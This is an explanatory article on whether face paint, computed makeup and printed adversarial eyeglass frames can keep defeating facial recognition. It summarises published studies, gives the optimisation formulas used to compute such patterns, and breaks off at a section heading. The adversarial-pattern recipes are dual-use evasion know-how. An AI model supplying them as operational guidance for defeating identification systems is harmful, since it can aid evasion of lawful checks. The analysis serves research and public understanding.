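# Whether worn accessories can keep evading facial recognition as the recognisers adapt

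## How face recognition works and what counts as evading it

Facial recognition automatically identifies people from images of their faces. It unlocks phones for their owners, compares travellers with their passport photographs at border gates, and helps police search camera footage for wanted people. The idea dates from the 1960s, and the first successful method, Eigenfaces, appeared in 1991. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020), deep learning changed the field in 2014, when DeepFace, a nine-layer neural network trained on four million face images, rivalled human accuracy on everyday photographs for the first time.

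Since at least 2010, artists and researchers have tried to defeat face recognition with face paint, glasses, stickers, masks and patterned clothing. Some of these only hide part of the face. Others carry an *adversarial pattern*, which is computed to make a model err. Both kinds have worked in published tests, but it is less clear how long they keep working. A pattern on a pair of glasses is fixed once it is printed, while the camera's operator can install a different model at any time.

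### From the camera to a match

A facial recognition system is a chain of programs. The *recogniser*, the model that turns a face image into an identity or a match score, comes late in the chain. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), which argues for abolishing the technology, gives the amount of data at each step of a typical modern system. One frame from a surveillance camera holds about two million pixel values. A *face detector* finds each face in the frame, and the system marks five landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. *Alignment* then turns, scales and shifts the face until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and crops the image to a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. The recogniser converts this square into a list of 512 numbers, the *face embedding*.

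None of the 512 numbers has to represent a recognisable feature such as the width of a nose. Developers train the recogniser on many images of many people, adjusting it until images of the same person lie close together and far from images of other people. Vakhshiteh and colleagues credit deep networks with strong stability under changes of lighting, pose, expression and partial covering, which had defeated older methods. To evade such a recogniser, an accessory therefore has to do more than make its wearer look unusual.

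The system compares the new embedding with those of the *gallery*, the stored faces. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the new face and $y$ is a stored one. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a score near 0 means no resemblance. The system reports a match when the score is above a set value, called the *match threshold*.

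Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had only three numbers. The gallery holds (2, 1, 2) for a certain woman, and a camera image of her bare face gives (1, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 3 and their products add up to 8, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. She then puts on patterned glasses, which change the first number in the camera's embedding from 1 to −1. The products now add up to 4, which halves the score to about 0.44. She evades a system with a threshold of 0.72, but a system with a threshold of 0.35 still reports her.

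*Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses a match threshold of 0.72, while *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance framework, uses 0.35. Both rely on ArcFace, a widely used kind of recogniser, but their developers tuned them on different material, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable. A wearer has no way of knowing how strict the system she is walking past is. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* also reports a recall of 0.81 on 200 test pairs. It therefore missed about one true match in five before anyone tried to evade it, and only misses beyond that rate should be credited to an accessory.

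### One stored face or many

*Verification* compares the new face with one stored face, for example to check that the person unlocking a phone is its owner. *Identification* searches the whole gallery to find out who the person is, if they are in it. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests verification on 10,000 pairs of images of the same person and 10,000 pairs of different people. For identification, it measures how often the right person comes first in the list of results, and how often they appear within a larger number of top results, up to the top 50.

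Position in the list matters because some searches use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates identification, where the threshold is above zero, from investigation, where it is zero. In an investigation, the system returns its best candidates for a person to look through, however low their scores. The woman with the glasses scores 0.44, so she sets off no automatic alarm at a threshold of 0.72, but she still heads the investigator's list if everyone else in the gallery scores 0.3 against her image. NIST therefore treats the rate of missed identifications as a function of the size of the gallery, the number of candidates examined and the threshold, and a report that an accessory "fooled" a system means little without all three.

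### Dodging and impersonation

*Dodging* means not being recognised as oneself, and *impersonation* means being recognised as a particular other person. ISO/IEC (2024), the international standard for testing defences against such attempts, calls the people who make them concealers and impostors respectively. An impostor has to get past any check for artefacts, pass the image quality checks and then match the targeted person. A concealer doesn't have to match anyone, which leaves far more room, because their embedding can move away from their usual one in any direction, while an impostor's has to reach one small region.

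An accessory can make its wearer match someone else while they still match themselves, because one image can score above the threshold for two people. A NIST evaluation counts impersonation as a form of evasion by definition, on the assumption that anyone who passes for someone else no longer looks like themselves. That is a fair description of the aim, but not necessarily of the scores. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) cites a result by Zhou and colleagues showing that, against a recogniser whose workings the attacker cannot inspect, successfully impersonating someone else does not guarantee avoiding a match with oneself. High impersonation rates are therefore weak evidence that an accessory protects its wearer from a search.

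Sometimes the system finds no face at all. Parlayıcı and colleagues count this as successful protection, because a system cannot match a face it has not found. The ISO/IEC standard treats it as a bad outcome for the person trying to avoid recognition, because a failed capture can trigger another attempt or bring in a member of staff. Which view is right depends on the place. An unattended street camera may record nothing useful, but at a border gate staff will question the traveller.

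### Where an accessory acts

| Stage | Accessories that act there | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sensor | Infrared light sources | The recorded image differs from what a bystander sees |
| Face detector | Face paint that breaks up the features; clothing with face-like prints | The detector misses the face or reports false ones |
| Alignment | Large items over the eyes, nose or mouth | Landmarks land in the wrong place and the crop comes out skewed |
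| Recogniser | Patterned glasses, stickers, makeup, printed masks | The embedding moves away from the wearer's stored one, or towards someone else's |
| Artefact check | Silicone masks, printed faces | The check flags the wearer or, if it fails, lets the artefact through |

The order of the stages limits what each accessory can do. A pattern on a shirt falls outside the crop, so it never reaches the recogniser and can only work by disrupting the detector. Glasses sit in the middle of the crop, so they can change the embedding directly. An accessory that defeats one detector may not work on a system that uses another, even if both systems use the same recogniser.

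The artefact check in the last row is *presentation attack detection*, or anti-spoofing. NIST's glossary entry *Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)* defines it as the automated determination of a presentation attack. It includes liveness detection, which looks for signs of a living person in front of the camera. In the ISO/IEC wording, a presentation attack means showing an artefact or human features to the sensor "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". This definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent. An image of a man in thick patterned glasses does not show why he bought them, and a check strict enough to stop him will also stop people who just like loud frames.

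Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) measured this trade-off for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. They ran 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 ordinary images; 27 of the programs looked for evasion as well as impersonation. With false alarms held to 1% of ordinary faces, the best program for each type of evasion missed none of the surgical and fabric masks, 5% of the flexible silicone masks, and 62% of one type that NIST chose not to describe. The perfect result on surgical masks means only that the program detected the masks, not that it identified the people wearing them. The test covered only software working on colour stills and video, not phones and gates that also measure depth or use near-infrared light, and the programs date from early 2023.

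### Why a small pattern can move an embedding far

A neural network is a long calculation, and calculus can show how its result would change with each of its inputs. Developers rely on this in training. They define a *loss*, a number that is large when the recogniser errs, and compute its *gradient*, which lists how the loss would respond to a slight change in each of the model's parameters. Then they adjust the parameters to bring the loss down. Someone who wants an adversarial pattern leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. For every pixel it shows whether brightening or darkening would push the recogniser further into error. Vakhshiteh and colleagues give the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method of 2014:

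$$n = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, l)\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image, $l$ the correct identity, $\theta$ the parameters, $J$ the loss, $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $n$ the alteration to the image. Every pixel changes in value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how small pixel changes add up. Suppose an accessory covers 1,000 of the 12,544 pixels, and a slight change to any one of them raises or lowers the similarity score by 0.0005, depending on the direction of the change. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.016 (0.0005 times the square root of 1,000). If every direction is chosen using the gradient, all the shifts lower the score, and the total is 0.5. That would take the woman in the earlier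 example from 0.89 to 0.39. Real networks do not respond this linearly, so designers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The simplified sum still explains how a modest-looking printed pattern can lower the score much more than a garish one drawn by hand.

Worn patterns obey somewhat different rules from alterations spread over a whole photograph. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

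$$x^{adv} = (1 - \mathcal{M}) \cdot x + \mathcal{M} \cdot p$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a mask that equals 1 on the accessory and 0 everywhere else, and $p$ is the pattern. So the pattern is small in area, but inside that area it can change the colours as much as it likes. It also has to come out of a printer and survive a photograph, and the designers of the printed eyeglass frames of 2016 wrote both requirements into what they optimised.

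### What the designer can know

The gradient depends on the model's parameters, $\theta$. In a *white-box* setting the designer can inspect the parameters and compute the gradient exactly. In a *black-box* setting the designer can see at most the outputs, as is the case for nearly anyone facing somebody else's camera. The usual workaround is to compute the pattern on a different recogniser that is open to inspection and hope that it also works on the target, which is called *transfer*. Researchers measure transfer by testing the pattern on a model that was not used to design it. In the protocol that Parlayıcı and colleagues examine, designers optimise on three of four standard recognisers and test on the fourth. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, transfer is easier when two models share an architecture and differ only in their training data, so a held-out model from the same family is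 a fairly easy test.

An individual pattern is designed for one wearer, and the designer has to repeat the work for the next. A *universal pattern* is meant to work for many wearers, including people whose images were not used to compute it. Wang and colleagues note that universal patterns are harder to optimise and succeed less often. Anti-recognition glasses sold in a shop need a universal pattern that also transfers across recognisers, because the manufacturer does not know who will wear them or which recogniser will be used.

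### What a fair test of lasting evasion would measure

Most published tests measure only whether an accessory fools a recogniser in the laboratory. In these tests, researchers photograph people wearing the accessory under controlled light and feed the pictures to an open model or a commercial service. In a second kind of test, people wear the accessory in front of a complete system, such as a phone that unlocks by face. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite 26 papers for the first kind and four for the second, and note that this research concentrates on older, classic recognisers.

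Showing that evasion lasts first requires a test on a recogniser that played no part in the design, preferably a newer one, running behind its own detector and alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed how much this can matter for digitally altered photographs. Most of the methods they surveyed had fed the recogniser the whole photograph or a rough crop, whereas deployed systems align the face first. When they ran finished images through a realistic detector and alignment, one standard method lost 30.5 of its 54.8 percentage points of dodging success. On three modern recognisers that the designers had not used, the same method lost 90 to 98% of its protection. A second method, which distributes its alterations differently, lost only 7% in the first comparison and 20 to 69% in the second. These figures don't carry over to glasses because they come from altered image files, but the warning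 about testing on the wrong input still applies.

Tests should also use different cameras and take place on different days. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) lists lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression as factors that affect a worn pattern before it reaches the recogniser. Patterns computed without regard to these lose much of their effect once a real camera records them. The wearer also cannot adjust the pattern in the street, so it has to keep working as the distance, angle and weather vary. Wei and colleagues find that the field still lacks studies across different systems and changed thresholds, and proper tests of wear and washing, which is a large gap in the evidence for a product meant to be worn every day.

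Evasion is hardest when the system's operator knows how the accessory works. The operator may add a check for artefacts, filter the image, or retrain the recogniser on altered faces (*adversarial training*). Tests against a system with none of these defences show only whether the accessory works before the operator adapts.

Any such test needs two controls. The first is the same wearer in a plain accessory of the same shape, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering skin. The second is a threshold set for the system under test at a stated false-match rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that thresholds copied from paper to paper since 2021 gave false-match rates of 2.3 to 5.4%, instead of the intended 1%, when the recogniser received whole photographs. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier.

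An accessory that fails these tests no longer works, but its maker may still be able to evade recognition by computing a new pattern against the new defence, an *adaptive attack*, and printing another pair. Evidence on whether one pair of glasses keeps working therefore does not settle whether glasses-makers as a group can keep up, or vice versa. Whether a pair keeps working can matter to the wearer even after they throw it away, because an operator who kept last year's footage can search it again with this year's recogniser.

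## Face paint and makeup, from 2010 to 2026

In 2010 the American artist Adam Harvey designed makeup and hairstyles that hid a face from software while leaving it visible to people. He called the project CV Dazzle, short for Computer Vision Dazzle, after the geometric patterns that the British navy painted on its vessels in the First World War to confuse observers about the ships' size and direction. Harvey explains on his project page, *CV Dazzle*, that the designs targeted the face detector. If the detector finds no face, the system has nothing to crop and the recogniser never runs.

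### How the Viola–Jones detector finds a face

Harvey targeted the most widely used face detector of its day. Viola and Jones described it in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). It was built for speed and could process 15 small images a second on an ordinary desktop computer. The program moves square windows of many sizes across a greyscale image and checks each position for a face.

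Each decision rests on simple contrasts between light and dark. A *rectangle feature* adds up the brightness of the pixels in one rectangle and subtracts the total for a neighbouring rectangle. To make this fast, the program first stores, for every point in the image, the sum $ii$ of all the pixels above it and to its left. The total for any rectangle then takes four look-ups:

$$\text{sum} = ii(4) + ii(1) - ii(2) - ii(3)$$

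Here 1 and 2 are the rectangle's top left and top right corners, and 3 and 4 are the bottom left and bottom right.

A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 180,000 possible rectangle features. During training, an algorithm called AdaBoost selects the few that best separate example faces from other images. The first feature it selected compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, because eyes are usually darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

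The detector turns each chosen feature into a yes or no, $h_t(x)$, which is 1 if the contrast in window $x$ looks like that of a face and 0 if it doesn't. It then groups the features into stages. A window passes a stage if the weighted sum of the answers reaches the stage's threshold $T$:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x) \ge T$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are larger for features that made fewer errors in training. Viola and Jones arranged 38 such stages, with over 6,000 features, in a *cascade*. The program rejects a window as soon as it fails any stage. Most windows contain no face and are rejected early, so the detector computed only about ten features per window on a difficult test set.

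The same design is also a weakness. A face has to pass all 38 stages, and later stages can't recover a face that an earlier one rejected, so someone who wants to go undetected only has to fail one. If every stage passed 99.5% of the faces that reached it, the cascade would find only 83% of faces (0.995 to the power of 38).

### Why paint and hair defeated it

Suppose, using invented numbers on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, that a woman's eye region averages 90 and her upper cheeks 150. The first feature counts towards a face if the difference is above 25, and here it is 60. Dark paint on one cheek lowers the cheek average to 125, and a pale patch around the opposite eye raises the eye average to 110. The difference is now 15, so the feature counts against a face. Dark hair across the bridge of her nose reduces the contrast that the second feature measures, so that feature also counts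 against a face. People still see a face because they don't depend on those two contrasts.

To find out what the detector relied on, Harvey generated the images that the detector scored as most face-like, using a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps varying its best candidates. These images had dark eye regions, a steady nose bridge, a shadow under the nose, and matching left and right halves. Ordinary makeup tends to strengthen these contrasts, so Harvey reversed some of them and made the two halves of the face differ.

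Harvey tested five looks on four trained versions of the detector that come with OpenCV, a free image-processing library. Looks 2 to 5 evaded all four. Look 1 evaded the three versions for frontal faces, but the version for faces in profile detected it. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, which published some of the looks, reports that they also passed tests against Facebook's photo tagger, Google's Picasa and a program called eblearn. These results come from a few still photographs, posed and lit much like passport pictures. Harvey warns that overhead light would move the shadows and change the outcome.

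Six years later, researchers replaced Harvey's observation of the detector with a calculation. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the paper that introduced the printed eyeglass frames, took 20 frontal photographs of celebrities and computed the smallest change to the face pixels that would make each one fail the first stage. The yes-or-no answers stood in their way, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, $\mathrm{sig}$, and minimised

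$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big((\tilde a_i-\hat a_i)\,\mathrm{sig}\big(k(f_i(x+r)-b_i)\big)+\hat a_i\Big)-T\right)+c\,|r|$$

Here $r$ is the change to the image $x$, $f_i$ is the value of a feature, and $b_i is its threshold. Each feature contributes $\tilde a_i$ on one side of its threshold and $\hat a_i$ on the other, $k$ sets how steeply the contribution changes between them, and $c$ sets the penalty for large changes to the image. The first part of the formula measures how far the face's score is above the stage's threshold, so if it is made small enough, the cascade rejects the face.

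The alterations hid 19 of the 20 faces from the whole detector, but they were visible, changing the colour values of a face pixel by an average total of 16.06. Sharif and colleagues then added glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black paint under the eyes and a winter hat to the pictures, choosing them for their colour and contrast. The detector now missed all 20 faces, and the average change to a pixel fell to 3.01, so the accessories accounted for much of the concealment. Sharif and colleagues worked only with image files and left the physical version to future work. It would not have been easy, since a small change in the light can alter a pixel by more than three units.

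### What ended the effect

Convolutional neural networks replaced the Viola–Jones detector, which also learned from examples but could only choose among differences in brightness between rectangular areas of an image. The networks learn their own filters, from edges up to whole facial parts, and training on varied photographs enables them to find faces that are partly covered or discoloured. If paint spoils the contrast between the eyes and cheeks, they can still use the mouth, the jaw and the outline of the head.

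Harvey dates the change in security systems to between 2013 and 2016. The change was probably uneven, since Sharif and colleagues still described Viola–Jones in 2016 as by far the dominant detector in practice. CV Dazzle became obsolete as a side effect of better detectors, and nothing in Harvey's account suggests that developers switched because of face paint.

Harvey says that his website has advised against looks 1 to 5 since 2016, and that their window of opportunity has passed. In an earlier version of the site, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), he asked journalists to consider whether a given design works against a given algorithm, rather than whether CV Dazzle "works". He also thought that photographs of the looks had probably ended up in training sets, so that networks had learned to find faces made up in this way. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence. In 2020 he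 made two new looks for use against neural networks, but he gives results only for the first five. Harvey writes of HyperFace, his later pattern for clothing, that camouflage "should be considered temporary, but especially technical camouflage".

These are a designer's judgements rather than measurements. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) provides a little indirect evidence from a trial in a corridor. The trial used a neural-network detector called MTCNN, which is a cascade like Viola–Jones. The paper reports that its system recognised one woman in 1.37% of the frames in which MTCNN had found her made-up face. A percentage that small requires at least 73 such frames, so MTCNN found her face repeatedly as she walked past. The cascade design alone therefore can't explain why Viola–Jones was so easy to fool. But her makeup was subtle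 and was never meant to stop detection, so the trial is weak evidence about bold paint.

### Makeup computed against the recogniser

Guetta and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the company NEC, accepted that the system would detect the face and tried to stop it from identifying the wearer. They also wanted makeup that an airport guard would not notice, so it could not resemble CV Dazzle.

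Their method starts with a map of the parts of a face that matter most to the recogniser. To draw it, they compute the gradient of

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2 - \|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 + 0.8\right)$$

where $f$ gives the face embedding, $x^a$ is a photograph of the participant, $x^p$ another photograph of the same person, and $x^n$ a photograph of somebody else. In training, developers use a loss of this kind with the two distances the other way round, to pull images of one person together. Here the gradient shows which pixels have the most influence on whether the participant resembles their own photographs or the stranger's. The researchers then added virtual makeup to the most influential region with an ordinary photo app, checked whether the recogniser still matched the face, and repeated the process until it didn't. A makeup artist copied the result onto the participant's skin.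 So the computation decided where the makeup went, and people decided what it looked like, using only everyday colours and techniques.

The recogniser used for the design was FaceNet. The one in the corridor was a 100-layer ArcFace model, which makes this a black-box test of transfer. (One sentence in the paper calls the ArcFace model the one used for the design, which looks like a slip. If it isn't, the result is much less impressive.)

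Twenty people aged 20 to 28, half of them women, each walked down the corridor three times past two cameras. They wore no makeup, computed makeup, or random makeup that measured about as colourful as the computed makeup or more so. The gallery held two photographs of each participant and thousands of other faces. Among the frames in which the system found a face, it recognised the participant in an average of 47.57% with no makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with computed makeup.

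Random makeup, used as the control, had unpredictable effects. It cut one woman's recognition rate from 34.74% to 4.39% but raised another's from 49.52% to 54.46%. In a preliminary test on digital images, the recogniser identified every face with random makeup and none with computed makeup.

However, the system also missed bare faces in more than half the frames, so many of them were already close to the match threshold and a modest drop in similarity would stop them matching. Guetta and colleagues had set the threshold at a cosine distance of 0.42. If distance means one minus similarity, as it does elsewhere in the paper, a face needed a similarity of 0.58 to match, which is fairly strict for a surveillance camera. With a looser threshold, the system would have recognised more people in all three conditions, but the paper does not show how many more.

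How long a person stays in view also matters. The cameras recorded ten frames a second, and the system raised an alert after recognising someone in seven frames. If those seven need not be consecutive and the detector finds the face in every frame, the average rates imply an alert after about 1.5 seconds for a bare face, 2 seconds with random makeup and 57 seconds with computed makeup. Almost a minute is long enough to walk down a corridor but not to queue at passport control.

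Nobody in this trial changed the recogniser in response to the makeup. A newer model would require a new test and perhaps new makeup.

### One painted pattern for everyone

Five years later, in work funded by the Luxembourg Army, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg looked for a universal pattern to replace individual designs, one simple enough for anyone to paint (*Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026). They allowed only stripes and chevrons. A short list of numbers for the colours, band width and angle defines each pattern, so the computer has far fewer values to search than if it set thousands of pixels separately.

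The program lays a pattern over the photographed faces at 40% opacity and computes the cosine similarity between the painted faces and reference images of the same people. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the pattern's colours, width and angle to lower that similarity, for up to 500 rounds. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran this search on photographs of 1,680 people from a public collection, using four recognisers, with ten random starts for each. One version of the search could use any colour, and a second had to stay close to a set list, as a soldier's face paint might. They then tested the patterns on ten recognisers, of which seven were convolutional networks and three were or included transformers, a newer kind of network that relates distant parts of an image more directly.

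Before painting anyone, the researchers used ChatGPT's image generator to apply the patterns to photographs of 32 people. The best pattern, chevrons in unrestricted colours, cut the ten recognisers' average accuracy on these pictures to 26.2%. Accuracy here means the share of pairs of photographs of the same person that a recogniser accepted as a match.

They then painted 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds, spending five to ten minutes on each pattern, and took 1,120 photographs in five poses at two distances. The effect was much smaller in these photographs than in the generated pictures.

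| Makeup | Guetta and colleagues: frames recognised, one recogniser | Borsukiewicz and colleagues: same-person pairs accepted, mean of ten recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.57% | 99.5% |
| Random | 33.73% | 94.9% |
| Computed | 1.22% | 80.2% (any colours); 82.8% (restricted colours) |

Recognisers varied widely around these averages. With the chevrons on, the two versions of FaceNet accepted only 48.7% and 55.3% of the pairs, while five other recognisers, including all three transformers, still accepted more than 90%. The researchers had computed the chevrons on one of those transformers, TransFace. It accepted 49.7% of the pairs in the generated pictures but 90.7% on real skin, so even white-box knowledge of the model did not keep the pattern effective once it was painted on. For IResNet100, a 100-layer convolutional network, acceptance rose from 11.7% in the generated pictures to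 95.0% on real skin.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks. In their physical tests with the chevrons, however, IResNet18 had the highest score, at 97.2%. It is the smallest of three convolutional networks of the same design trained on the same data. The largest scored 95.0%, and the middle one only 80.1%. With 20 volunteers, some of this may be chance, but it is hard to read these results as a clear advantage for transformers.

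In the Ben-Gurion trial, a 100-layer ArcFace model recognised people wearing computed makeup in 1.22% of frames, yet a closely related network of the same depth accepted 95.0% of the pairs in Luxembourg. Three differences probably account for most of the gap. The Ben-Gurion makeup was designed for each wearer, while the Luxembourg chevrons were not tailored to individuals. The Ben-Gurion cameras recorded compressed video of people walking in a corridor, whereas the Luxembourg volunteers posed for sharp, evenly lit photographs, all taken on the same day. The Luxembourg team also tuned each recogniser's threshold that day on the same people's bare faces, which favours the recogniser. We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because all three changed at once.

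Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their setting favoured the recognisers, and they suspect that the paint would work better elsewhere. Several volunteers could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. The researchers suggest that phones use very strict thresholds, and that the paint might therefore also work in searches among billions of people, where different faces are harder to tell apart. The suggestion about searches is speculative, and they did not test it. The paint lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person, but not always below the threshold, and a search without a threshold could still find the wearer.

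The results are also relevant to CV Dazzle, because chevrons across the face are about as bold as Harvey's designs. The recognisers matched more than 90% of the pairs, which they could hardly have done without a usable crop of the painted face. By 2026, bold paint alone evidently did little to hinder a modern system.

Wearers of a universal pattern don't need personal designs, but the operator has only one pattern to retrain against or flag, a further weakness that the trial did not explore. The wearers could switch to new chevrons, but the whole group would have to switch together.

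### Makeup advice for protesters in India

On 11 October 2026 the Indian actor Richa Chadha gave makeup advice on X to protesters who were being filmed without their consent. She suggested drawing an extra eye or a pair of lips, painting camouflage colours on the skin, and covering the eyebrows with concealer. The Indian Express examined the advice, traced the idea to CV Dazzle, and pointed out that the Ben-Gurion experiment had not shown that just any unusual makeup would work.

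The two trials support that caution. Improvised makeup is closer to the random makeup they tested than to their computed designs. People wearing random makeup were still recognisable in about a third of the corridor frames, and a random painted pattern lowered average accuracy in Luxembourg by only 4.6 percentage points. Cameras at a protest can also film someone for hours rather than seconds, and the police need only one good frame to identify them.

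Neither study tried to disrupt the alignment step or tested drawn-on eyes or lips, which might disrupt it. Covering the eyebrows might also help, but both methods would have to be tested on the system in use.

Whether or not the makeup defeats the software, people with extra eyes painted on their faces are very easy for human observers to pick out, as The Indian Express notes. An officer can follow one of them through the crowd or wait until the paint comes off. If thousands of people wore such makeup, it would single out nobody in particular, but a handful of protesters would be more conspicuous with it than without it.

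The Indian Express also reports that India's 2023 data protection law exempts much of the data processing used to investigate offences, and sets no match thresholds or specific retention periods for police face recognition. In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the Delhi Police's use of the technology on protesters. Unless the courts or parliament set a limit, makeup worn in October 2026 may have to evade whatever recogniser the police are using years later.

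## Printed eyeglass frames, 2016

Sharif and colleagues' 2016 work targeted the recogniser, apart from their test on the face detector. They computed a coloured pattern for the front of a pair of thick-rimmed glasses, printed it, and wore the glasses in front of a camera. They wanted the frames to look ordinary to bystanders, so that a wearer the software failed to recognise could plausibly say it happened by chance.

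*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits the 2016 eyeglass-frame study as the first on physical attacks against face recognition models. People had earlier fooled such software with printed photographs, 3D masks and makeup, but liveness checks could stop most of the photographs and masks, and the makeup research had used older algorithms such as Eigenfaces. The 2016 glasses carried a computed pattern and worked against a deep neural network.

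### Recognisers with a fixed list of people

Sharif and colleagues started from a 39-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues had trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. It scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test on everyday photographs. But it couldn't recognise Sharif's team, so it would have misidentified them whatever they wore. The team kept its first 37 layers, which extract features from a face, and trained new final layers on about 40 photographs per person. They trained one recogniser to identify ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. They trained another to identify 143 people, including 140 celebrities and three members of the team, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer. The first correctly identified 97.43% of the photographs held back from training, and the second 96.75%.

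Both recognisers were what *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls *closed-set*. The list of people is built into a closed-set recogniser's final layer, and for every face it receives, it divides a total probability of 1 among those people. It therefore always names somebody unless the operator adds a threshold. An *open-set* recogniser compares the face's embedding with a gallery of stored embeddings, so it can match people who played no part in its training. A police watchlist needs an open-set recogniser because the names on it keep changing.

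### What the computer minimised

To make the wearer pass for a target $t$, Sharif and colleagues looked for the colouring $r$ of the frames that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer without glasses. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set how much weight the two practical requirements get against the aim of fooling the recogniser.

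The loss measures how far the recogniser is from naming the target. If $f_j(x)$ is the probability it gives to person $j$, then

$$\mathrm{loss}(x,c) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} - f_c(x)$$

With ten people on the list, the loss is 1.46 when the recogniser assigns a probability of 1 to person $c$, and 2.46 when it assigns a probability of 1 to someone else. For dodging, the researchers replaced the target with the wearer's own identity and reversed the sign, so that the computer maximised the loss.

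Adding up the loss over many photographs prevents the program from tailoring the pattern to a single one. Such a pattern would be useless on a living person, whose pose and expression change, whereas one that works on 30 different photographs has a fair chance of working on the next. The program also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at random in every round, since glasses never sit in exactly the same place.

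$TV$ stands for *total variation*, which measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A pixel that differs by 3 levels from the neighbour below it and by 4 from the neighbour beside it adds 5 to the total, while a pixel in a plain area adds nothing. Keeping the total low therefore produces smooth patches of colour. These patches look more natural than sharp speckles, and cameras record them more reliably.

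$NPS$ is the *non-printability score*. Printers cannot produce every colour that a screen can show, so the score penalises colours far from all those in the printable set $P$. For one pixel of colour $\hat p$ it is

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

and the program adds up the scores of all the pixels. Because the formula multiplies the distances, one close match is enough to make the score small. If there were only two printable colours, at distances of 0.5 and 0.02, the score would be 0.01. At distances of 0.5 and 0.4 it would be 0.2.

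Computing a pattern using about 30 photographs took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing one cost about 22 cents. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues doubt that just anyone could use such glasses, because high-quality copies are hard to make.

### From image files to print

Sharif and colleagues first tried the method on image files alone. When it could alter any pixel of the face, all 20 simulated attackers evaded the 2,622-person network, and another 20 all impersonated their targets. Pixels changed by an average of 1.7 colour levels, probably too little to see.

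Nobody could reproduce such changes on skin, and printing would probably ruin them. When the researchers printed and scanned their patterns, the average error per pixel was 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the size of the changes.

That comparison is a little too pessimistic about faint patterns, because random errors largely cancel out and computed changes add up. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested the question directly, using photographs of everyday things instead of faces. They altered the pictures, printed them, photographed the printouts with a phone, and counted how many alterations had stopped working:

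| Method of alteration | Lost in printing, changes of up to 16 levels | Lost in printing, changes of up to 2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| One crude step | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| Many small steps towards a chosen wrong answer | 72.2% | 82.1% |

Some faint changes survive printing, but most finely tuned ones don't. The whole-face changes of 2016 were faint and had been finely tuned over as many as 300 rounds, so Sharif and colleagues were probably right to expect them to fail in print.

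Eyeglass frames cover a small area, but the changes within it could be much larger than the printing error. The frames took up about 6.5% of the recognisers' 224-by-224-pixel images, or roughly 3,260 pixels. In image files, changing only the frames was enough to dodge all three networks in every attempt. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the two small networks and in 91.67% of attempts on the network with 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues suspect that with so many people in the network, other identities sometimes lie between the wearer and the target, which makes the target harder to impersonate.

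### Three wearers in a windowless room

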